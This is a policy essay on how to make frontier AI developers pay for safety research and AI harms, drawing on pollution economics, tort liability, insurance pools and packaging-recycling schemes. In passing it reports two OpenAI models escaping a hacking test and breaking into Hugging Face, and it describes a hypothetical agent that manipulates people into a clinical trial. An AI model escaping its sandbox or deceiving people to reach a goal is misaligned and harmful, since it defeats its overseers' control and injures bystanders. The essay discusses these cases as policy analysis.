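Simon Caney (2009) gives the polluter-pays principle an important role but thinks it has three limitations, and he supplements it with a version of the ability-to-pay principle. Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, objects that Caney's combined view does not distinguish emissions that are easy to avoid from those that are hard to avoid, and that it requires very little of poor people, even when they created the costs. Knight's distinction strengthens the case for charging AI developers, because nobody has to train a frontier model, whereas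 a family that burns coal to keep warm has few alternatives.

The companies might answer that they have less choice than it seems. In an interview with Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice leaves them all worse off. A company that slows down doesn't stop the race, and it may believe it is safer than its rivals, so it carries on. This is a reasonable excuse for not slowing down alone, but a much weaker one for not paying a charge that applies to every competitor.

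Under the beneficiary-pays principle, developers would share the bill with others who gain from AI. Chip makers and investors profit from frontier AI, and customers presumably get more from it than they pay. If AI eventually makes medicine cheaper for everyone, the whole public would benefit, which is an argument for funding safety research through general taxation. Customers may pay part of a charge on developers anyway, through higher prices.

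The ability-to-pay principle has problems too. The Blog of the APA's *Introducing Climate Ethics* (2021) notes that if the duty to pay doesn't depend on having caused the problem, it is unclear why anyone has that duty. The principle can also discourage people from doing the useful things that make them able to pay. For AI, it gives no reason to charge a rich developer rather than an equally rich bank.

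Edward Page compared these approaches in detail and concluded that a workable climate policy has to combine all three. That seems sensible here too, but only contribution explains why AI developers in particular should pay. Benefit and wealth are more useful for setting the amount. They would support charging a small laboratory less than a company with billions in revenue, and having taxpayers cover part of the total if it is very large.

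### Paying for knowledge

Cleanup deals with a known harm, and people can check the result. When a contractor digs up a drum of solvent, the neighbours can see that it is gone. But a safety research project may find nothing, and if it does find something, competitors can use the result for free.

*A Tale of Two Market Failures*, by Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004), explains why companies do too little of this kind of research. A company that doesn't pay for its pollution has little reason to use a cleaner method. A company that invents a cleaner method receives only part of the method's value, because competitors learn from it and competition keeps the price down. Technology for reducing pollution is therefore "doubly underprovided by markets".

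Suppose that each of five developers imposes an expected external cost of $1 billion on the public, and that a $150 million research project would reduce each developer's risk by 10%. The project would be worth $500 million to society. No developer would save anything by funding it unless the law charged developers for the risk. Even then, a developer that funded the project alone would save only $100 million, which is $50 million less than the project costs, so it would decline.

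The five could split the cost, with each paying $30 million and saving $100 million. But a developer that stayed out while the other four went ahead would save $100 million and pay nothing, so each has a reason to hold back. Five companies are few enough to bargain with one another, as Coase's farmer and rancher do, and might well reach a deal. Bargaining would be harder if some of them doubted the risk, or if new competitors kept arriving and using the results for free.

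So far, goodwill has been the only reason to make such a deal, since no law charges developers for the risk. That may be one reason the Frontier Model Forum's safety fund is so small.

The project can be worth funding even if it might fail. If it has a 50% chance of working, the expected saving for all five is $250 million, which is more than it costs. Below a 30% chance, it isn't worth doing. But nobody can estimate these chances well in advance, and for AI safety research even the benefit of a success is hard to measure.

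Government energy research suggests how uneven the results of required safety research could be. Jaffe and colleagues cite work which found that the US government's breeder reactor and synthetic fuel programmes of the 1970s were a monumental waste, while its solar cell programme from the same years had significant benefits. A later review by the National Research Council, covering about two decades of federal work on energy efficiency and fossil fuels, concluded that only a handful of programmes had proved highly valuable, but that those few justified the cost of the whole portfolio. A town that hired a contractor to clean up ten dumps would not accept success at only a few. A duty to fund research has to allow for many failures, which makes it harder to tell honest failure from work that nobody seriously attempted.

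Jaffe and colleagues conclude that governments should usually both put a price on pollution and support research into reducing it. They warn that supporting technology can be costly if it replaces the price. Grist reports that studies of climate policy have repeatedly found the combination more cost-effective than either measure alone. In the example of the five developers, a charge for harm would lead each developer to pay for any project that cost less than its own $100 million saving. Shared research that costs more needs another source of money.

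That source could be ordinary taxes, which governments use to pay for most basic research. If developers already paid for the risk they created, a levy for the $150 million project would be easy to defend, because each developer would still come out $70 million ahead. Without such a charge, the public gets the entire $500 million saving, while each developer pays $30 million and gets nothing in return. A developer could then argue that the public should pay under the beneficiary-pays principle. The best answer is that developers created the danger, so reducing it is not a gift to the public.

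Pigou's book contains some precedents for linking a charge to how the money is spent. Britain taxed petrol and car licences and spent the money on the roads that cars wore out. The economist Alfred Marshall suggested that anyone who built a house in a crowded district should have to help pay for free playgrounds. But Pigou's example for scientific research was a law that provided public grants for agricultural science.

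The comparison in the third premise therefore holds better for research into pollution control than for cleanup. The polluter-pays principle has traditionally allowed taxpayers to help fund pollution-control research. If the earlier premises are right, developers have a duty to contribute to AI safety research, but it doesn't follow that they must pay for all of it.

### How much research is worth paying for

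The argument doesn't establish how much developers should pay. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) tries to calculate how much society as a whole should spend. He starts from the value of about $10 million per death prevented that US government agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than the roughly $85,000 that the US produces per person each year.

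The model has one representative person, who divides an income between consumption and reducing a risk of extinction. The risk strikes once, at the end of a period of some years. Spending reduces it, but each further dollar achieves less than the last. The person should keep spending until another dollar would do as much good as consumption as it would by reducing the risk. Jones rearranges this condition as follows:

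*safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life*

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. For a quick estimate, Jones assumes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, and values the rest of an average American's life at 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying these three numbers gives 0.018, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income on reducing the risk.

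The full model uses less cautious assumptions and gives a much higher answer. In its baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This result includes only the lives of people alive now. If the person also cares about one future generation of the same size, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP a year.

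Nobody knows the right values for the model's inputs, so Jones ran it 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk, for example, was equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. The zeros came from runs where the risk was small or where spending did little to reduce it. With every other assumption at its baseline, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1% makes it best to spend nothing.

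Some of these assumptions are cautious. In a survey that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI among more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. He also points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%, although he doesn't suggest that this was the right amount. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes in general, even without any special concern for the distant future.

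The estimate of effectiveness is the weakest part. Economists have studied the value of a life for decades, but there is hardly any evidence on how much spending a year's GDP on safety would reduce the risk of extinction. Jones assumes it could eliminate anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk, with every value equally likely. That is a reasonable way to show the range of possible results, but the 8.1% average depends heavily on this assumption.

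There is also a limit to how fast research can grow. Jaffe and colleagues note that training scientists takes time, so a sudden increase in funding partly goes into higher wages for existing scientists. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and the present field of AI safety probably could not use a large fraction of that well. However, Jones's figure covers any measure that reduces the risk, and it might be easier to spend more on some of those, such as stockpiling medical supplies, than on research.

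Frontier developers could not pay $310 billion a year alone. If five developers each spent as much on safety as Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in mid-2026 (about $40 billion a year, by Epoch AI's estimate), they would still be more than $100 billion short. Jones's model also can't show who should pay, because in it the person who faces the risk is the one who pays to reduce it. He ends the paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research.

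### When the developer and the regulator disagree

Jones treats the risk as a number everyone agrees on, but even the field's pioneers disagree about it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has called such fears overblown. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this kind of disagreement causes problems for Pigouvian taxes.

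Suppose a developer expects to earn $2 billion by releasing a model. The regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that the model will do $500 billion of harm to outsiders, which gives an expected cost of $5 billion. The developer puts the chance at 0.1%, for an expected cost of $500 million. If the law charges only for harm that happens, the developer expects to come out $1.5 billion ahead and releases the model. By the regulator's estimate, the expected net loss to society is $3 billion.

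The regulator could instead charge the full $5 billion in advance, which would stop this release. But it also wants the developer to test the model on a limited number of people, because the results would help both of them decide what to do next. An optimistic developer expects good results from the test and a profitable release afterwards, so it values testing more than the regulator does and will include too many people. To correct for this, the tax has to depend on how optimistic the developer is. The regulator can't observe that, and asking wouldn't work, because the correct tax is higher for optimists and so every developer would claim to be worried.

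The paper's solution is to regulate testing and release directly. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the model to everyone or only to a limited group of testers. After seeing the results, it either approves the full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. The regulator needs only its own estimate of the risk to make these decisions. A tax could achieve the same result if it confiscated the developer's revenue whenever the developer made the wrong choice, but such a tax would in effect be a ban.

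Direct approval also works better when developers can't pay for the damage they do. In one version of the model, a tax can't exceed the developer's revenue from sales. If a developer with $2 billion of revenue agreed with the regulator that a $500 billion disaster had a 1% chance of happening, it would expect to pay only $20 million.

These results depend on debatable assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so if the regulator is too fearful, the policy they rate best keeps useful models off the market. They also assume that developers are never more worried than the rest of society. That may be wrong for some developers, since Anthropic's chief executive has asked the whole industry to coordinate on slowing down. The results also require that the developer can reverse a release. If it can't, as with a model whose parameters anyone can download,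 the regulator has to decide once, without learning from a trial. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes on actual harm work well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risk, and courts can make companies pay.

The problem is less serious for a levy meant mainly to pay for research, because the levy doesn't have to influence each release decision. A legislature could set the rate to raise enough money for the research it wants, without first determining what a developer believes. The levy would also pay for research on how to build safer AI, which is still needed after testing has shown a regulator that a system is too dangerous to release. The approval system in the paper does not provide this research. The paper's economic model has only one developer and returns any tax revenue to households, so it leaves out research that several companies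 could share.

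## Who should be charged when harm is diffuse or has not yet happened

Anyone who wants to charge an AI developer for harm will often have less evidence of who caused it and what it damaged than in a case of local pollution. When solvent leaks from a metal-plating works, for example, the neighbours know whose tank it came from and which wells it spoiled.

AI harm, like farm pollution, can have many possible sources, which makes it difficult to decide whom to charge. For example, a fraudster could have written a convincing letter with any of a dozen AI models.

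Losses can also be too small for anyone to pursue. If AI-written scams take $20 each from two million people, the victims lose $40 million in total, but none will hire a lawyer over $20. A class action or a state attorney general can sometimes recover the money for everyone. Other harms give nobody a right to sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives election interference and misinformation as examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024).

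The worst harms AI could cause have not happened yet. If a model has a 1% chance of helping someone start an epidemic, there will most likely never be a victim or a court case, but the public has still borne the risk.

### Who counts as the polluter

Suppose a developer publishes a model's parameters. A stranger trains the safeguards out of the model, and a gang uses the modified version to shut down a hospital's computers. The stranger and the gang are more to blame than the developer, but they may be anonymous or unable to pay. The developer knew before the release that anyone could do this and that it could never recall the model. The European Commission's old definition of a polluter included anyone who creates the conditions for damage, so it would probably cover the developer.

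Open-weight models also help people who pay nothing for them, including the hospital's own security staff. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that once models with hacking skills are widespread, publishing another one may help defenders more than attackers. A fair charge would therefore depend on how much danger the release added beyond that of the models people could already download, which is hard to estimate.

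A different case is a shop that builds a customer-service agent on a developer's model and switches off the checks on refunds, which lets thieves empty its customers' accounts. The shop could have prevented the loss most easily, by leaving the checks on. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior says that frontier developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. That seems right, because if the developer always paid, the shop would have little reason to keep the checks on.

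A careful developer can also add to the danger by releasing a strong model that provokes a rival into rushing out a worse one. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) traces this pattern to the founding of OpenAI. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Weil thinks that Meta plausibly helped other developers catch up when it released Llama 3.1, but that nobody could win a lawsuit over the effect on rivals. Courts have good reason to stay out of this, because the rival chose to hurry and every successful company puts pressure on its competitors. A levy on all frontier developers would cover the danger from the race without requiring proof of who provoked whom.

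A developer whose models have harmed nobody may be careful or may just have been lucky. A developer with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and even at 5% a year it has a 60% chance. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the risk of a rare disaster is low. Motorists have to buy insurance before they hit anyone, and Congress taxed chemical companies whose waste had never leaked. But the comparison with pollution is strained here, because soot plainly exists, while experts disagree about the size of the risk from AI by a factor of ten or more. It's easier to justify charging this developer for work that would reduce the risk than for compensation, since it has no one to compensate.

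The July 2026 escape of two OpenAI models from a hacking test is a much easier case, because no stranger, deployer or customer was involved. OpenAI chose the test and built the closed environment. According to MacCarthy and Beier, OpenAI's researchers did not monitor the models and gave them all the time and compute they needed to keep trying to break out. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) compares the escape to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s in which a mill owner who had not been careless had to pay when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Today English courts apply the rule from that case only to isolated escapes from land.

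American law is less settled. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Weil says that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. Product liability doesn't help victims much, because it covers only products that a company sells or distributes. Ramakrishnan would use ordinary negligence law, which has no such limit. A victim would then have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and after July 2026 developers can't easily argue that such an escape was unforeseeable.

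### When nobody can trace the harm

Joint and several liability, the rule in many Superfund cases, still requires someone to show that a company contributed to the harm before charging it. That is impossible if one of several companies did all the damage and nobody knows which one.

The California Supreme Court faced this problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). From the 1940s until 1971, doctors prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Some of the women's daughters later developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, mostly to the same formula, and Judith Sindell could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the pills. Each would owe a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. A company with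 30% of sales would pay $300,000 of a $1 million award. Over many cases, it would pay for roughly as much harm as its own pills had caused.

Market-share liability works for DES because one company's DES was as dangerous as another's, but AI models differ greatly in how dangerous they are. If a careful developer had 40% of the market and a careless one had 10%, the careful developer would pay four times as much for frauds that the careless one's model had mostly made possible. Most American courts have refused to extend market-share liability to asbestos for a similar reason, since some asbestos products are much more dangerous than others.

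Ramakrishnan points out that judges have also helped victims by relaxing the usual rules of proof in asbestos cases, and that they are often lenient about the cause of an injury when the defendant was clearly negligent. This could help victims of an AI-assisted attack, but less so if the attackers used an open-weight model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep logs of what customers did with it. Once anyone can download the model, there may be no logs, and a victim will struggle to prove that the attackers used it. Requiring that proof can therefore make a company less likely to be held liable if it chooses the riskier kind of release.

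In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1988), the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed a way to charge polluters without tracing the pollution to individual sources. Under this scheme, which economists call an ambient tax, a regulator measures the total pollution in a lake or river and charges every possible source according to that total.

Suppose ten farms surround a lake, and each lets 8 tonnes of phosphorus a year run into it. The regulator can measure only the total of 80 tonnes. Every tonne does $1,000 of damage, and the target is 50 tonnes. The regulator taxes each farm $1,000 for every tonne the total is above the target, so each owes $30,000. A farm can keep 3 tonnes out of the lake for $700 a tonne. This costs $2,100 and lowers its tax by $3,000, so the farm does it. If all ten farms do the same, the total falls to 50 tonnes and nobody pays any tax.

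Each farm must pay for the whole excess, because if they split the bill, a farm that kept out one tonne would spend $700 to save $100. But charging every farm the full amount raises far more than the damage costs, and it makes a careful farm pay for its neighbours' pollution. A wet year could also wash in extra phosphorus and leave all ten farms with a bill, however careful they had been. Segerson's scheme partly makes up for this by paying farms when the total falls below the target.

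Florida has tried something similar near the Everglades. Under a 1994 law, farms south of Lake Okeechobee pay a per-acre tax, and they could avoid scheduled increases if phosphorus from the whole area fell by more than 25%. Phosphorus has fallen by more than half on average, but the state also required each farm to adopt better practices, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the tax.

An ambient tax would be a very good way to get developers to fund shared research. In the earlier example of five developers and a $150 million research project, a developer would save only $100 million if it paid for its own risk alone or under market-share liability with five equal shares, so it would not fund the project by itself. Under an ambient tax, each developer would pay for the total risk and save $500 million, so any one of them would fund the project by itself.

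No instrument measures the total risk from AI. A regulator could count incidents instead, but it would have to rely mostly on developers to report them. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their experiments went wrong. A tax on each case would give the companies an incentive to investigate fewer.

### Damage beyond what a company can pay

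A company known to have caused a disaster may still not have enough money to pay for the damage. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. It has little reason to prevent damage beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes:

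| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected damage to the public | Expected loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the developer pays for a disaster however careful it was. The programme's cost plus the developer's expected loss comes to $60 million for the basic programme, $75 million for the advanced one and $205 million for the comprehensive one. The developer therefore chooses the basic programme, even though the comprehensive one would spare the public another $1.8 billion of expected damage for an extra $190 million in programme costs.

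Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, because a developer that takes enough care can avoid liability altogether. On these figures, it helps only if courts don't require too much care. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer pays $50 million and owes nothing after a disaster, which is less than the $60 million for the basic programme. If courts insist on the comprehensive programme, the developer is better off keeping the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

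The prospect of bankruptcy can also make a company more reckless. Suppose a developer has already caused more damage than it can pay for, but the courts have not yet ruled. Ramakrishnan points out that it may rush out a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it has little left to lose.

The nuclear industry faced the same problem in the 1950s. Electricity companies didn't want to build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress capped the industry's liability and promised government money above the private insurance. It later replaced most of that promise with a pool funded by reactor operators. As of 2024, each nuclear site carried $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166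 million for each of its reactors, whoever caused the accident. With about 95 reactors, that makes about $16 billion available. Congress decides what to do about any damage above that.

No accident has seriously tested the pool. Three Mile Island, the worst American accident, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan has cost well over $100 billion, enough to exhaust the American pool several times over.

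The pool also gives operators only a modest reason to fund research, because a well-run reactor owes as much as a badly run one and nobody contributes until after an accident. It does make them care about one another's mistakes. After Three Mile Island they set up an institute to inspect every plant, though they were probably more worried about public opinion and new rules than about the pool. Prevention has never depended on liability alone, since a company needs a federal licence to run a reactor. Weil thinks a cap like this makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than to prevent catastrophes.

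A government could instead require AI developers to insure themselves against as much damage as insurers will cover. Insurers might then demand tests or pay for research that reduces their losses. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work unless developers are liable. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will set prices that encourage developers to reduce risk. The Institute for Law & AI, in a reply, is more hopeful about insurers but calls for intervention rather than "blind optimism".

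Cyber insurance supports the pessimists, because insurers can price the risk of cyberattacks but do little to reduce it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers still have no good way to verify how secure their customers are.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds for damage too large for insurers. Investors in such a bond put up money in advance, earn interest on it, and lose it if a specified disaster happens. They would presumably want evidence that a developer was safe, but avoiding a bond costs less than researching it.

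### Paying for a rival's disaster

*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Ben Gil Friedman, 2025) proposes a pool for AI like the nuclear one. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Friedman takes the idea from the associations through which American insurers pay a failed competitor's customers.

Suppose that each of five developers has $50 billion to lose and a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. If each pays only for its own disasters, it expects to lose $500 million a year (1% of $50 billion), and research that reduced everyone's risk by a tenth would save it $50 million. Under Friedman's rule, a disaster at any one of the five would cost all of them everything, so each would expect to lose about $2.5 billion a year. The same research would then save each developer about $250 million,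 so a $150 million project would be worth funding even if the other four refused to help.

Unlike ordinary liability, this gives developers a real reason to fund shared research. Friedman expects them to develop and share tools for keeping AI systems under control, to watch one another, and perhaps to set up a joint insurer. But in this example the disaster bankrupts all five, and the victims still recover only half their losses. A legislature would probably want to cap each company's contribution, which would weaken the incentive.

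Each company's contribution would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests estimating that risk partly from compute and AI revenue, which are easy to measure but reflect a company's size more than its care. A large developer with excellent safety research could therefore owe more than a small, careless one, and both would have reason to dispute the formula.

The insurers' associations have not always encouraged caution either. In *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* (1997), Lee, Mayers and Smith found that insurers owned by shareholders made riskier investments after states created these associations. That may be partly because customers no longer had to check whether their insurer was sound. Bystanders in an AI disaster never had a chance to check the developer, so this effect should be weaker for AI.

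### Charging for near misses

Weil wants courts to hold frontier AI developers strictly liable for the harm they cause, as they would someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger. Since no court could collect damages for human extinction or for a catastrophe that bankrupted the company, he would also charge developers for near misses.

In his example, an AI system has to recruit patients for a clinical trial. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company can afford to compensate those patients. But a system that deceives people to reach its goal might have done much worse, so the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took.

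The size of this extra charge depends on how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. If a catastrophe would do $5 trillion of damage and there are 1,000 near misses for each one, a charge of $5 billion per near miss would cover it, and a large developer could pay that. If there are only ten, the charge would have to be $500 billion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. Weil accepts that his proposal would not work if near misses are rare, and says that governments might then have to approve AI systems in advance, as they do with drugs.

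The American courts are another obstacle. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. For a break-in that did $10 million of damage, the limit would usually be around $90 million, which is much too low for Weil's proposal.

The proposal also depends on someone suing. The Hugging Face break-in was close to an ideal test of it, since the break-in did limited damage and suggested that similar systems could do far more. Hugging Face's chief executive said the company would not take legal action for the time being. According to Axios, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, so a case could still follow.

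If the charge worked, a developer would have good reason to study its own models. It could not always buy insurance instead, because California, New York and some other states don't let companies insure against punitive damages. But the developer could also avoid the charge by concealing near misses or not looking for them. Ramakrishnan considers this a general flaw in liability. A company that investigates a danger can cite its diligence in court, but it also creates evidence that it knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages.

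Weil says that liability will not produce enough safety research. He suggests that governments offer prizes and subsidies, and that philanthropists cover some of the gap. Under his proposal, developers would pay for harm and near misses, while governments and philanthropists would pay for much of the research.

### A bill for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for American states in July 2026. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable when their models cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage could come from one event or add up over 12 months, which helps the bill cover harm spread over many people.

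If one frontier developer built its model on another's, both would be jointly and severally liable. A company that published a model's parameters would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the release, even if someone else had modified the model. A company that only deployed a model, such as the shop that switched off the checks on refunds, would be exempt from this bill, although victims could still sue it under other laws.

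The bill treats developing and training frontier models as dangerous in themselves, so it would cover an escape during testing. But the Hugging Face break-in probably did too little damage to count. Developers would pay nothing extra for near misses, which Weil most wants to charge for.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. This is plausible for a disaster that costs $2 billion, which a large developer could pay and would want to avoid paying, but much less plausible for an epidemic that costs trillions. The bill does not require developers to carry insurance or do research, and it would not help victims collect from a company that cannot pay damages. It would stop developers from using contracts to shift their liability to customers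 or force victims into arbitration, but they could still argue for years about whose model had caused the harm.

### The case against relying on lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean W. Ball (2025) objects to making developers pay for what their customers do. If a thief plans a fraud over the phone, the victim can't sue the phone company. American law usually protects companies that provide basic services like this, because people can misuse them in endless ways. Ball thinks AI is becoming such a service, and that making developers pay for every misuse of intelligence would be close to making them pay for everything people do.

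Ball also has practical objections. Victims tend to sue the company with the most money. When the Chinese start-up Monica AI built an agent on models from Anthropic and Alibaba, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue for any harm, even if the start-up had caused it. Judges and jurors with no expertise would write the first safety standards, and one bad ruling could set back the whole American industry. Only about half of the money from tort cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% under the federal programme that compensates people for vaccine injuries.

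The practical objections are strong, especially if much of the money would go to lawyers. The comparison with phone companies is less convincing, because a phone company doesn't listen to every call, while the developer of a hosted model processes every request and already refuses some. The developer of an open-weight model can't refuse requests, but it chose to give up that control when it released the weights.

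Ball's objection doesn't extend to models that escape from tests. More than a year before the Hugging Face incident, he wrote that OpenAI should probably be liable if a model broke out of a test and began defrauding people. For misuse by customers, he would let government-licensed private organisations set safety standards for developers. Developers that met them would be protected from lawsuits over misuse unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Research on controlling AI systems is among the safeguards he wants to encourage, so a developer could earn legal protection partly by doing safety research. This would reward research more directly than any of the liability proposals.

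### Before or after the harm

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that governments should leave safety to lawsuits when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, because the companies can then decide which precautions are worth the cost. Rules set in advance are better when a company could not pay for the damage or when its victims would probably never sue.

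By this test, liability after the event is usually enough when an escaped model breaks into one company. The developer knows its own systems best, investigators can trace the attack, and a large developer can afford to pay for the damage. If the victim prefers not to sue, a state attorney general may take legal action. Liability is also usually enough when a chatbot injures a customer, as long as the courts don't demand impossible proof of what happened inside the model.

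A developer couldn't pay for the damage from a trillion-dollar epidemic, and victims of frauds that could have come from any of a dozen models wouldn't know whom to sue. Both cases need some kind of charge or duty before the harm occurs. In 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote that it might be premature to regulate AI development in detail and that tort law was the best way to govern it. Now that dangerous capabilities have begun to appear, he thinks the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must give independent people the power to check that they do.

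Shared research needs funding in advance even where lawsuits work well, because most of its benefit goes to companies and bystanders who did not pay for it. A levy based on revenue or compute would not reward developers for being careful, but it also would not discourage them from looking for dangers, since they would owe the same amount whatever their researchers found.

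## Extended producer responsibility: how producers are made to run and fund cleanup

Extended producer responsibility (EPR) requires whoever puts a product on the market to fund or organise its handling after use. One empty plastic tray does too little harm for a town to sue the company that sold it, but billions of trays fill landfills and litter rivers. Many governments therefore use EPR to charge the company when it sells the tray, wherever it ends up. Producers usually meet the duty through an organisation they own together. AI developers could set up a similar organisation to commission the safety research that none of them would pay for alone.

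### Sweden's idea

In most rich countries before the 1990s, towns collected household rubbish and taxpayers paid for it. A company that packed its food in a material nobody could recycle paid none of the extra cost. In a 1990 report to the Swedish environment ministry, the researcher Thomas Lindhqvist proposed a way to change this, according to ILSR's *The Concepts of Extended Producer Responsibility and Product Stewardship* (1993).

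Extended producer responsibility aims for "a decreased total environmental impact from a product", according to Lindhqvist's definition, which the Nordic Council of Ministers quotes. It makes the manufacturer responsible for the product's whole life, especially for taking it back, recycling it and disposing of what is left. Making companies pay for this was also meant to encourage them to design products that cost less to recycle.

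*Extended Producer Responsibility in Cleaner Production* (Lindhqvist, 2000) distinguishes several types of responsibility. A fridge maker with financial responsibility must pay someone else, such as the local council, to collect and recycle its old fridges. If it has physical responsibility, it must organise the collection and recycling itself. Informational responsibility means telling recyclers which gases the fridges contain and how to remove them safely.

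A developer that paid a university to study its models would have financial responsibility for safety research, and one whose own staff did the research would have physical responsibility. Informational responsibility would mean giving outside researchers the documents and access they need. A legislature could combine these, as EU law does by making electronics producers pay for recycling and give recyclers free information about new products.

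Sweden's 1994 law aimed to move the job of collecting and recycling waste from municipalities to producers (Ebbesson 2004, *Producer Responsibility in Sweden*). But since January 2024, municipalities have again collected packaging from households, and the producers pay them for it.

### Following a plastic tray

Suppose a British company sells ready meals under its own brand, in plastic trays that it buys from a factory. The law usually treats the brand owner as the producer, because it chose the packaging. If the meals came from abroad under a foreign brand, the importer would be the producer. EU electronics law similarly treats whoever first sells the product in a country as, broadly, the producer, so that the authorities have someone they can enforce the law against.

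These rules are harder to enforce against a foreign company that sells directly to customers. EU law requires packaging producers that sell this way to appoint a representative in each member state where they sell, which is expensive for a small firm. In October 2026 the European Parliament voted to exempt small companies from this requirement until 2035, according to Packaging Europe's *EU Parliament votes to exempt small businesses from representative rules until 2035* (2026). The vote sets out Parliament's position and does not yet change the law.

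The ready-meal company registers and reports how many tonnes of each packaging material it has sold. Britain exempts companies with a turnover of £1 million or less, or with 25 tonnes of packaging or less. It charges the main fees only to companies above £2 million and 50 tonnes. These thresholds exist because collecting reports from every corner shop would cost more than it raised. The compute and revenue thresholds in AI laws have the same purpose.

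The company then pays a fee per tonne, which covers what councils spend on that type of packaging. In 2025 the British rate was £423 for plastic and £192 for glass. A producer therefore owed about 1.3 pence for a 30-gram plastic tray, or about £1.27 million for 100 million of them.

In Britain, a government body sets and collects these fees. In most other European countries, producers set up a producer responsibility organisation to carry out their duties jointly. It sets and collects their fees, hires waste companies or pays councils, and reports the results to the government, which sets the targets. EU countries, for example, had to recycle 65% of their packaging waste by weight by the end of 2025. Auditors can check a producer's reported tonnage against its sales records, and recyclers' claims against what they weighed at the gate, although some producers never register.

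### Charging less for a better design

A flat fee per tonne rewards a company for using less plastic, but not for using plastic that is easier to recycle. For example, sorting machines often can't detect black trays, so a recycler may throw them away while recovering clear ones. Fee modulation deals with this by charging less for designs that are easier to recycle and more for the rest.

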